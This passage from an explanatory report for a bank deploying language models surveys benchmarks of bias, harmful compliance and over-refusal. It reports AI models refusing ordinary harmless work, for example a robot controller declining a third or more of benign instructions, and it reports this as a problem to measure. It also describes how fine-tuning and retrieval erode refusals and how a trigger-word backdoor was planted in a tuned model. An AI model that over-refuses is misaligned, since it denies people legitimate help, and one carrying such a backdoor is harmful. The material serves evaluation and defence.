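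The class averages need some caution because the audit classifies nine models in the hallucination test as proprietary and six as open-source, but its model list has seven closed models and eight with publicly downloadable weights. The numbers would match if the researchers had counted the two DeepSeek models as proprietary. Reclassifying those two as open-source could widen or narrow the gap between the averages.

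Taken with *HALF*, the audit suggests that closed models had some advantage in 2025, particularly over small open-weight models and under deliberate attack. There is much weaker evidence that being open or closed itself affects demographic bias. Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine models, Karvonen and Marks found similar bias in open and closed models, and *HALF* found gaps between areas several times larger than its overall gap. None of these studies includes a current frontier model.

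### Instructions and internal edits

In their mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions meant to prevent discrimination, and none reduced the gap in denial rates for all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general reminder of anti-discrimination law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

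The legal reminder also made the reasons vaguer. Across the four models, minority areas got "Other" as the reason significantly more often in 35 of 60 combinations of state and group, up from 20 without the reminder. The unusual chat format may have weakened the instructions, so a bank might get better results, but it shouldn't assume that a sentence in the system prompt has solved the problem.

With open weights, the bank can also change the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for sex. While the model was running, they moved each activation, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

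new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and the edit changes nothing else in the activation. It reduced the hiring gaps in all four open-weight models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni group, a clue that would remain if names were removed from résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

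A customer of a closed service can't make this edit, so open-weight models have an advantage for a bank with the engineers to make it. The edit suits decisions in which race and sex should never count. A medical assistant sometimes needs to know the patient's sex to diagnose correctly, so its developers would have to check that the edit hadn't removed useful information along with the bias.

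## Measuring content safety and refusals

A bias test compares customers who should get the same reply. A content safety test has to settle an earlier question, which is whether the assistant should help a customer at all. The assistant can get this wrong in two directions, so the bank needs two rates:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests the assistant helped with ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = acceptable requests the assistant refused ÷ all acceptable requests

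A single refusal rate can't replace separate rates for harmful and legitimate requests. An assistant that refuses 10% of a mixed set of requests might be refusing only the fraudulent ones, or it might be refusing requests at random.

A reply to a harmful request can be safe without being a refusal. If a customer asks for a payslip with £15,000 added to his salary, the assistant might reply that this would be fraud and explain which bonuses and overtime a lender will count. A bank that treated every non-refusal as harmful would mark this reply down, even though it is one of the best the assistant could give. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts only unsafe compliance as a failure on a harmful request.

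### Why the policy comes first

Both rates depend on a list of which requests are harmful, and no list suits every field. A pharmacist who asks an assistant for the largest safe dose of a sedative for an elderly patient needs a number, but a pupil who asks a school's homework assistant the same question should probably be talking to an adult. Refusing the pharmacist would therefore be an over-refusal, while giving the pupil the dose would be a safety failure.

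A bank's policy can also be stricter than the law. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests assistants against the written manual of a synthetic bank, and several of the manual's rules go further than the laws they paraphrase. A "violation" in that study is a breach of the manual and may be legal. A bank wants to measure such breaches, but two banks with different manuals can't compare their violation rates.

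*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much a policy's wording affects the scores. Contreras wrote ten policies, generated test prompts from each with a tool from Contreras's own company, and ran them on 20 models in mid-2025. The models followed the misinformation policy 95.7% of the time but the professional advice policy only 53.8% of the time. The advice policy requires a disclaimer and discourages specific, high-stakes recommendations, so a pharmacist's assistant that gave exact doses, as it should, would often fail it.

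Contreras also dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the automatic scorer applied the policies inconsistently. Five of these were about professional advice, including one from someone who had found a lump and wanted to know whether to worry. If a scorer applies a policy inconsistently, the bank should probably rewrite the policy before attributing failures to any model.

This uncertainty about advice also seems to apply to general-purpose models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Much of a bank's business is specialised advice, so a bank using such a test would have to relabel many of the "harmful" requests as ones its assistant should answer.

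The policy should also specify what a refusal contains. About 23% of the refusals in that study gave no reason, and for GPT-4o the figure was 92%. A customer who gets a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, phone the bank or give up.

### What the rates mean for 100,000 queries

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful under its policy. With a harmful compliance rate of 10%, it answers 10 of the harmful queries. With an over-refusal rate of 0.5%, it refuses about 500 of the 99,900 harmless queries. If it also refuses the other 90 harmful queries, about 85% of its refusals are of harmless queries.

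Now suppose a more cautious model has a rate of 2% on both measures. The number of bad answers falls from 10 to 2, and the number of customers turned away rises from about 500 to about 2,000. The bank can compare the two models with a threshold:

threshold = extra wrongful refusals ÷ bad answers avoided

Here the ratio is about 1,500 ÷ 8, or 187. The cautious model is the better choice only if one bad answer does more harm than 187 wrongful refusals. A forged payslip that gets someone a £200,000 mortgage might well do that much harm, but a slightly too detailed account of how lenders check payslips probably doesn't.

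The threshold also depends on how many harmful requests the bank gets. It falls to about 19 if the bank gets 1,000 of them instead of 100. The bank therefore needs to estimate this number from its own chat logs before it can choose between the two models.

Published tests don't have this mix. XSTest, a well-known test of over-refusal, pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones that look similar. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so an overall accuracy score weights the errors as if nearly half of customers' questions were unsafe. It is also too small to measure low over-refusal rates reliably. At a rate of 0.5%, a test with 200 acceptable questions would record no refusals about 37% of the time. Acceptable questions are easy to collect from chat logs, and the bank should use thousands.

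Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether users keep chatting by comparing what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. There was enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. If refusals lowered the share by as much at the bank, between 15 and 85 of the 500 customers would leave the chat because of the refusal. But the logs come from general chatbots, most of the models are old, and the bank's customers can't easily abandon their mortgages. Many would phone instead, which would also cost the bank money.

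### An audit of 21 open-weight models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates on 21 open-weight models with four public tests. The widest differences were on OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 toxic ones.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | 0.0% |
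| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Llama 3 8B almost never helped with a toxic request, but it refused one harmless prompt in nine. DeepSeek R1 7B refused fewer harmless prompts but helped with more toxic requests. Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the same size, did well on both measures, so a small model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. Airavata, a model developed for India, did badly on both measures.

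Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation across models between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of helping with harmful ones (r = −0.03). They conclude that one can't infer anything from a model's refusals about how it handles harmful requests. Without one model, Airavata, the correlation in their published OR-Bench figures is about −0.4, which would mean models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to help with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, even that could be chance. Either way, the correlation is too weak for a bank to estimate one rate from the other.

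They also conclude that refusal behavior varies less within a family of models than between families, and attribute this to how each developer trains its models after pretraining. The explanation is plausible, but the statistical tests fell short of significance, and Llama 3.3 70B is an exception in the table. It refused hardly any harmless prompts and helped with more toxic ones than the smaller Llama models did, a pattern closer to that of the Mistral models. A bank that has tested one model in a family should therefore still test any other it plans to use.

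The rates also vary widely between tests. DeepSeek R1 7B gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, 12.4% in XSTest and 0.2% in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 2.8% of those in BOLD, which come from Wikipedia and don't sound risky. Most questions about mortgages don't sound risky either, so OR-Bench rates would overstate how many of the bank's customers each model refuses to help. The measured rate of harmful compliance also depends on which model grades the replies. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with one grading model and 1.12% with another.

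### Unequal protection

Al Hasan and Biswas used ToxiGen to compare how models treat messages about different groups. Comparing raw refusal rates can mislead. Suppose an assistant refuses 5% of harmless messages and 95% of harmful ones, whoever they are about. If 10% of the test messages about one group are harmful and 30% of those about another are, the refusal rates are 14% and 32%, although the assistant treats both groups identically. The remedy is to calculate each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix:

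adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on harmless messages × harmless share of the whole test) + (refusal rate on harmful messages × harmful share of the whole test)

When 20% of the messages in each group are harmful, both groups have a rate of 23%. In the audit, adjusting the groups to a common mix rarely changed a group's rate by more than one percentage point.

The clearest inequality was in over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused a message from someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

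Only one model's results clearly support the audit's other main claim, that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave unsafe replies to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. For DeepSeek R1 7B, the rate was lowest for mental disability, at 0.05%, and highest for Jewish people, at 0.59%. Jais, a model from the Middle East, did worst on prompts about women. Protection is uneven, as Khorramrouz and Levy also found, but the least protected group varies by model.

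### Seventy-two models in control of a robot

The largest gap between open-weight and closed models comes from health care. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. It could refuse or reply with commands for the robot. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

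The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. These are the averages for six families:

| Family | Access | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% |

Size and age account for part of this. Among open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto found that violations fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in log size and by 13 points for each standard deviation increase in release date. After they controlled for both, model family explained almost nothing, although four families are too few to be sure. Age matters for closed models too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest type of closed model in the study, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as high as those of the worst open-weight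 models.

Release date can't explain the whole gap, because closed models did better than open-weight models of the same age. Size might explain much of the rest, but providers of closed models don't disclose it. The open-weight group included models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, and 17 of its 46 models were Llama models, all with violation rates above 60%. A bank that could run a large, recent open-weight model would probably see a gap smaller than 49 points, but the study's data can't show how much smaller.

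Medical fine-tuning, which is further training on medical material, made no consistent difference to violation rates. Of 14 medical models compared with the general models they were built from, seven had lower rates, and the average improvement of 3.4 points could easily be chance. A hospital shouldn't assume that a "medical" model is more careful with patients. Reminding models to be responsible lowered the average violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it made one small medical model refuse 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

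The study also measured over-refusal by testing the models on a harmless rewrite of each instruction. On average, models refused 11.9% of these rewrites, and a model's refusal rate had no clear relation to its violation rate across all 72 models. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions with the fewest violations tended to refuse harmless instructions most often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. A hospital that chose one of these models for its low violation rate could therefore get a robot that refuses much of its ordinary work.

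Some of the violations depend on a policy that the models may not have had. One "harmful" instruction tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine. A doctor could properly give this order, and nothing in the instruction identifies the speaker. Models were more likely to follow instructions about devices and delayed emergencies than those about theft or smashing equipment. A hospital could get better results by listing in its system prompt who may change a machine's settings, though it would have to test that.

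GPT models also wrote most of the instructions and did all the grading, which might favour some model families. Any such bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since Claude and Gemini did better than the GPT models.

### Scores for well-known models

AIR-Bench covers a much wider range of harms. According to LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench*, its risk categories come from government regulations and company policies, and models earn credit for safe engagement as well as for refusals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected these scores in November 2025.

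| Model | Access | Overall | Content safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open-weight | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.51 |

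The closed models average 0.74 and the open-weight models 0.63. That 11-point gap is much smaller than the 53-point gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, both closed models. On content safety alone, Qwen3 scores within 2 points of GPT-5, and Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should handle with care, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. The HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected at the same time include XSTest, which does measure it, but all six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates models. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests also in HELM Safety, still separates them. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on it, Llama 4 Maverick 0.66, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok 4 0.40. Gemini and Maverick both average 0.91 across the five HELM Safety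 tests, because their high scores on the easier tests offset their low scores on HarmBench, where both often helped with harmful requests.

Newer AIR-Bench results are scarce. LLM Stats lists one, a score of 0.88 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly all leading developers publish capability scores but that responsible AI testing isn't keeping up with new models, which probably explains the scarcity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still used AIR-Bench in July as one of nine indicators for its "current harms" grades. Anthropic got a B-minus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which both release open weights, a C-minus. xAI, which makes Grok, failed. These grades also cover privacy, watermarking and military use, so they are weak evidence of how any one model would respond to a bank's customers.

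*The Safety Divide*, a narrower test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives an equally mixed result. Its researchers gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts, ten times each. When a prompt asked for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, the models gave harmful replies 44% of the time. On a "guardrail score" out of 100, Microsoft's Phi-4 got 84 and Google's Gemma 3 got 57. (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 99 by refusing nearly everything, and the researchers left it out of most results.) Of the two closed models they tested for comparison, GPT-4o got 94 and GPT-5 got 75, below Phi-4.

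GPT-5 may be safer than its score indicates. ADL suggests that it scored lower because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would refuse. ADL also scored replies by searching them for words such as "weapon", "steal" and "fraud", with some human review. This method could count a bank assistant's warning about fraud as harmful. ADL used only ten prompts and calls the work exploratory.

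### Requests about finance

CNFinBench, a Chinese finance benchmark, is closer to the bank's needs. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on it in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*. Two of its parts check whether a model immediately rejects a prompt designed to draw it into a violation. The "internal security" prompts come largely from enforcement cases and financial misconduct, and the "application security" prompts from incident reports, security tests and simulated chatbot logs. Other language models graded the replies out of 100.

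| Model | Access | Internal security | Application security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | Open-weight | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Open-weight | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Closed | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 68.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 68.1 | 78.6 |
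| ICE-INTERN 7B | Open-weight, finance-tuned | 80.8 | 90.8 |

On average, the six closed models scored 13 to 14 points higher than the 11 general open-weight ones. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 account for nearly all of this gap. The other three closed models averaged 73 and 79 on the two parts, compared with 72 and 75 for the open-weight group.

ICE-INTERN 7B looks safer than most of the models in the table, but it scored at or near zero on much of the rest of the benchmark, including credit scoring and fraud detection. It may simply have been unable to carry out the harmful requests. The bank should read safety scores alongside scores for ordinary work, as it should with fairness scores.

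Recognising fraud is also a different skill from refusing to help with it. GPT-5 scored only 26.2 on a task that involved recognising fraudulent payments, while DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 71.6. One possible cause of GPT-5's low score is that Ding and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer. If graders counted unfinished replies as safe, the limit could also have raised some refusal scores.

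### Refusals vary by subject

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests on one subject may readily help with them on another. In June 2026, *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on requests for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing, using 20 scenarios for each kind, and later repeated the test on five closed models. The table shows the share of replies that gave substantial harmful help.

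| Subject | Open-weight average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election interference | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

Both open-weight and frontier models were weakest on scientific fraud and surveillance. Llama 3.3 70B, the most careful of the open-weight models, never helped with environmental crime but helped with surveillance in 52% of cases. GPT-5.2 never helped with corruption or trafficking but helped with scientific fraud in 40% of cases. For the open-weight models, the subject explained 36% of the variation in replies, while the choice of model explained only 15%.

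Models refused most often on subjects with their own criminal laws and enforcement agencies. Bugaud does not claim that this is the cause, since models have probably also seen more text about such crimes. Results also differed widely within subjects. Among corruption requests, the open-weight models never helped with obstruction but helped with money laundering 38% of the time. A bank that relied on the average for corruption would underestimate the risk that matters most to it. The bank should report harmful compliance separately for each subject in its policy, such as forged documents, money laundering and access to other people's accounts.

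The two columns don't compare open-weight and closed models fairly, because Bugaud tested them under different conditions. The open-weight models ran at 4-bit precision with no system prompt or filter, while the closed ones ran through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with its own instructions and filters. Copilot may also decline some requests because they are unrelated to programming. The 12% versus 3% comparison in the bank's hypothetical test has the same weakness. The pattern across subjects is better evidence than the gap between the columns, although no human checked the automatic grades.

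### Are closed models safer?

*RefusalBench* provides the most useful recent evidence because it measures refusals of both dangerous and harmless prompts. It tested 22 models, most of them from 2026, on prompts about biological research. It ranks them by Youden's J, the share of clearly dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. In this selection, the middle column shows the share of clearly dangerous prompts refused, calculated by adding J to the share of harmless prompts refused.

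| Model | Access | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 100% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight | 93% | 0% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 96% | 4% | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 73% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 100% | 91% | 0.09 |
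| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 10% | 4% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

Nine of the 22 models refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, and eight of those nine are closed. This supports the claim that closed models are safer, if "safer" means only that they help with fewer harmful requests. The one open model among the nine, Kimi K2.6, also refused nearly all the harmless prompts, so it would be useless to a biologist. But several closed models also refused many harmless prompts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has open weights, came second overall. Grok 4.20 came first, less than a year after Grok 4 had the lowest AIR-Bench score of the eight models. Either xAI improved its models quickly or they do much better on biology than on other subjects.

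One measure of the overlap between the classes is how often a closed model scores better than an open-weight one when both are picked at random from the same test. This would happen 50% of the time if the classes did not differ. The figure is about 60% for Youden's J on RefusalBench and 69% on AIR-Bench. On the two parts of the finance benchmark, it is 77% and 91%, leaving out the finance-tuned models. The figure for the robot study must be near the top of this range, because at least three-quarters of its closed models had lower violation rates than the median open-weight model.

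Closed models therefore have an advantage, which is largest in tests that count only harmful compliance and include many small or old open-weight models. The advantage shrinks when tests also count over-refusal. Part of it may come from the providers' filters, which a bank could match by adding its own. CAISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of December 2026 or uses a British bank's policy. A bank that knew only that one of two models was closed and the other open would be right to expect fewer harmful answers from the closed one. It would have much less reason to expect the closed model to refuse fewer honest customers, who outnumber dishonest ones by about a thousand to one.

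## How adapting a model changes its safety

Published refusal rates usually describe a model as its developer released it. A bank that builds an assistant on the model adds document search and often a filter, and may also fine-tune the model on examples it chooses. Each change can alter which requests the assistant refuses, so a good published score may not hold for the finished assistant.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

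Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests and suitable replies. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights for a different purpose. If a bank fine-tuned a model, its examples would mostly show customers asking for something and getting it, and nothing in the training would penalise the model for no longer refusing harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share of replies with the highest harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A bank therefore can't avoid the problem by using a closed provider's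 tuning service. Fraud was among the subjects where refusals weakened most consistently.

Results with domain data vary widely. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was trained on medical exam questions and then helped with 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test. Paramkusham (2026) trained smaller models on questions from the same collection and found a much smaller effect in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that each model didn't refuse.

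| Model | Original | After healthcare data | After legal data | After finance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama did not refuse any requests before it was adapted, so adaptation could not reduce its refusals. An earlier version of the paper reported that legal data had raised Llama 3.2 1B's rate to 70%, but the scoring script had searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed those written with curly apostrophes.

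Model size, training method and scoring could all help explain the gap between the two studies. Paramkusham also cites 2025 work by Kathleen Fraser and others, who found that seemingly trivial changes in set-up substantially alter the safety results of fine-tuned models. A bank therefore can't use another study's results to determine how much safety its own model would lose when adapted.

Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. Among the medical models that Nakao and Takemoto tested as robot controllers, the UltraMedical versions were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, two medical versions of Qwen3 also scored lower than the originals, 4.50 against 5.60 at 8 billion parameters and 4.85 against 6.40 at 32 billion. The developer's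 choice of data and method seems to matter more than the subject the model is adapted to.

A general safety test can miss an assistant's compliance with harmful requests in its own field. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available fine-tuned models on 100 general harmful requests and on harmful requests from each model's field. The last column shows the result after a repair to the models' weights.

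| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Requests in its field | In its field, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

All three Llama 2 models look perfectly safe when tested only on general requests. Chhabra and colleagues don't report how the original models handled the requests in each field, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the harmful compliance in the third column.

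### Defences

The repair relies on the same kind of internal direction as Karvonen and Marks's edit for hiring bias, but strengthens it instead of removing it. Chhabra and colleagues found this "refusal direction", r, in the same way, by comparing the original model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Medical fine-tuning had weakened Llama 2's signal along this direction by about a quarter. The repair changes the weights of one layer so that its output, h, becomes:

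new h = h + α(r · Πh)r

Πh is the part of the output that matches patterns typical of harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the repair. An ordinary question should produce little of that part, so the repair should barely affect the answer. On 1,000 harmless instructions, refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods. Those instructions were general, so a bank would need to test questions that sound risky, such as whether a broker may round up a customer's income. The researchers tuned α separately for each model.

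*RefusalGuard* prevents the damage during training instead. It adds a penalty whenever the training moves the model's activations along its refusal directions:

total loss = error on the task + λ × movement along the refusal directions

With this penalty, harmful compliance after the medical training was 4% to 5% instead of 33% to 38%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. The penalty may not account for all of the drop in harmful compliance, because *RefusalGuard* trains small edits to the model's activations, while the comparison model was trained with small additions to its weights.

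The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the training data, but it has worked poorly. When Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still nearly four times the original model's rate. Paramkusham tried three defences, and none reduced harmful compliance in the two models that refused harmful requests to begin with. Mixing in safety data raised harmful compliance by almost 10 points on average. Three runs of Gemma 2 2B on finance data that differed only in their random seed ended with rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%. Most of the "safety" examples were helpful answers rather than refusals, and training on them alone raised Gemma's rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A bank that tries this defence should use real refusals and test the exact model it will deploy, since another run of the same training may produce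 a model that behaves differently.

Downloading a model that someone else has fine-tuned carries a further risk, because the trainer may have hidden harmful behavior in it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests in a normal test. The rate rose to 63.3% when they added three nonsense words to each request. No ordinary test set would contain those words, so the bank also needs to know who trained the model.

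### Retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less likely to refuse harmful questions without any change to its weights. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question twice, once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, which it was told to rely on. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. The table separates searches that returned only harmless paragraphs, about 95% of the total, from those that returned a harmful one.

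| Model | Access | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Open-weight | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Open-weight | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

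An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with harmless documents, and found two patterns. Some models put the documents to harmful use, such as by turning a description of how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the requests in a model's safety training to trigger a refusal, but they didn't test this.

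Gemma 7B seems not to have had this problem, but it was bad at using documents for any purpose, and it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

A partial replication, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested five newer open-weight models on 346 harmful questions, using documents the researchers chose. When a document contained the harmful answer, all five models gave more harmful replies than they did without documents. When the documents covered the topic but not the answer, Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe than without documents, Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and the other three were at least as safe. Irrelevant documents made every model safer, so longer prompts alone don't explain the Bloomberg result.

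Differences between the studies could explain this. An and colleagues used older models and one automatic judge, and their harmful questions included requests for tailored financial advice, some of which a bank might allow. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests for advice and counted a reply as harmful only if two of three judges agreed. Both studies support a warning about harmful documents, but the danger from harmless documents depends on the model. Neither study tested a current frontier model.

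For the imaginary bank, the risky document might be its own fraud manual for staff, which lists the mistakes that give away a forged payslip. The bank should keep this manual out of the documents that the customer assistant searches. It should also test the assistant on harmful requests with the real search switched on, and record the reason for each refusal. In the replication, many refusals were only statements that the documents lacked the information. Such a refusal may disappear when someone uploads a new document.

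### Guard models

A bank that runs an open-weight model can replace a closed provider's filters with a guard model, a language model trained to check messages. Some guard models are trained on a fixed list of harms, while others take a written policy as input each time they run. For the second kind, the software sends the bank's rules with the customer's message or the assistant's draft reply, and the guard model returns a verdict on each rule. One rule might forbid help with creating or altering proof of income but allow explanations of how lenders check it. The bank can change a rule by editing its text.

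Guard models that check for a fixed list of harms can have large gaps. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three of them grade the same replies. WildGuard flagged 23.0% of replies to questions about financial crime, Llama Guard 17.2% and ShieldGemma 0.8%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so it would give a bank almost no protection against fraud.

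Guards that read policies have trouble with complicated ones. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models and five guards on 1,000 conversations, with policies that averaged about 20 rules. The models had to name every rule a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did best, with a perfect list in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

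This scoring is stricter than a bank needs, because the bank mostly wants to know whether to block the message. A guard that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 54% of cases. Still, bank policies have many exceptions. For example, an assistant mustn't discuss another person's account unless the customer has power of attorney. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better when the policy was more clearly structured, so restructuring the policy is an easy improvement to try first.

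Researchers at the American bank Capital One measured accuracy and delay together. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, tested guards on policies that their own guard, AdaGuard, hadn't seen in training. Their measure, F1, counts both kinds of error:

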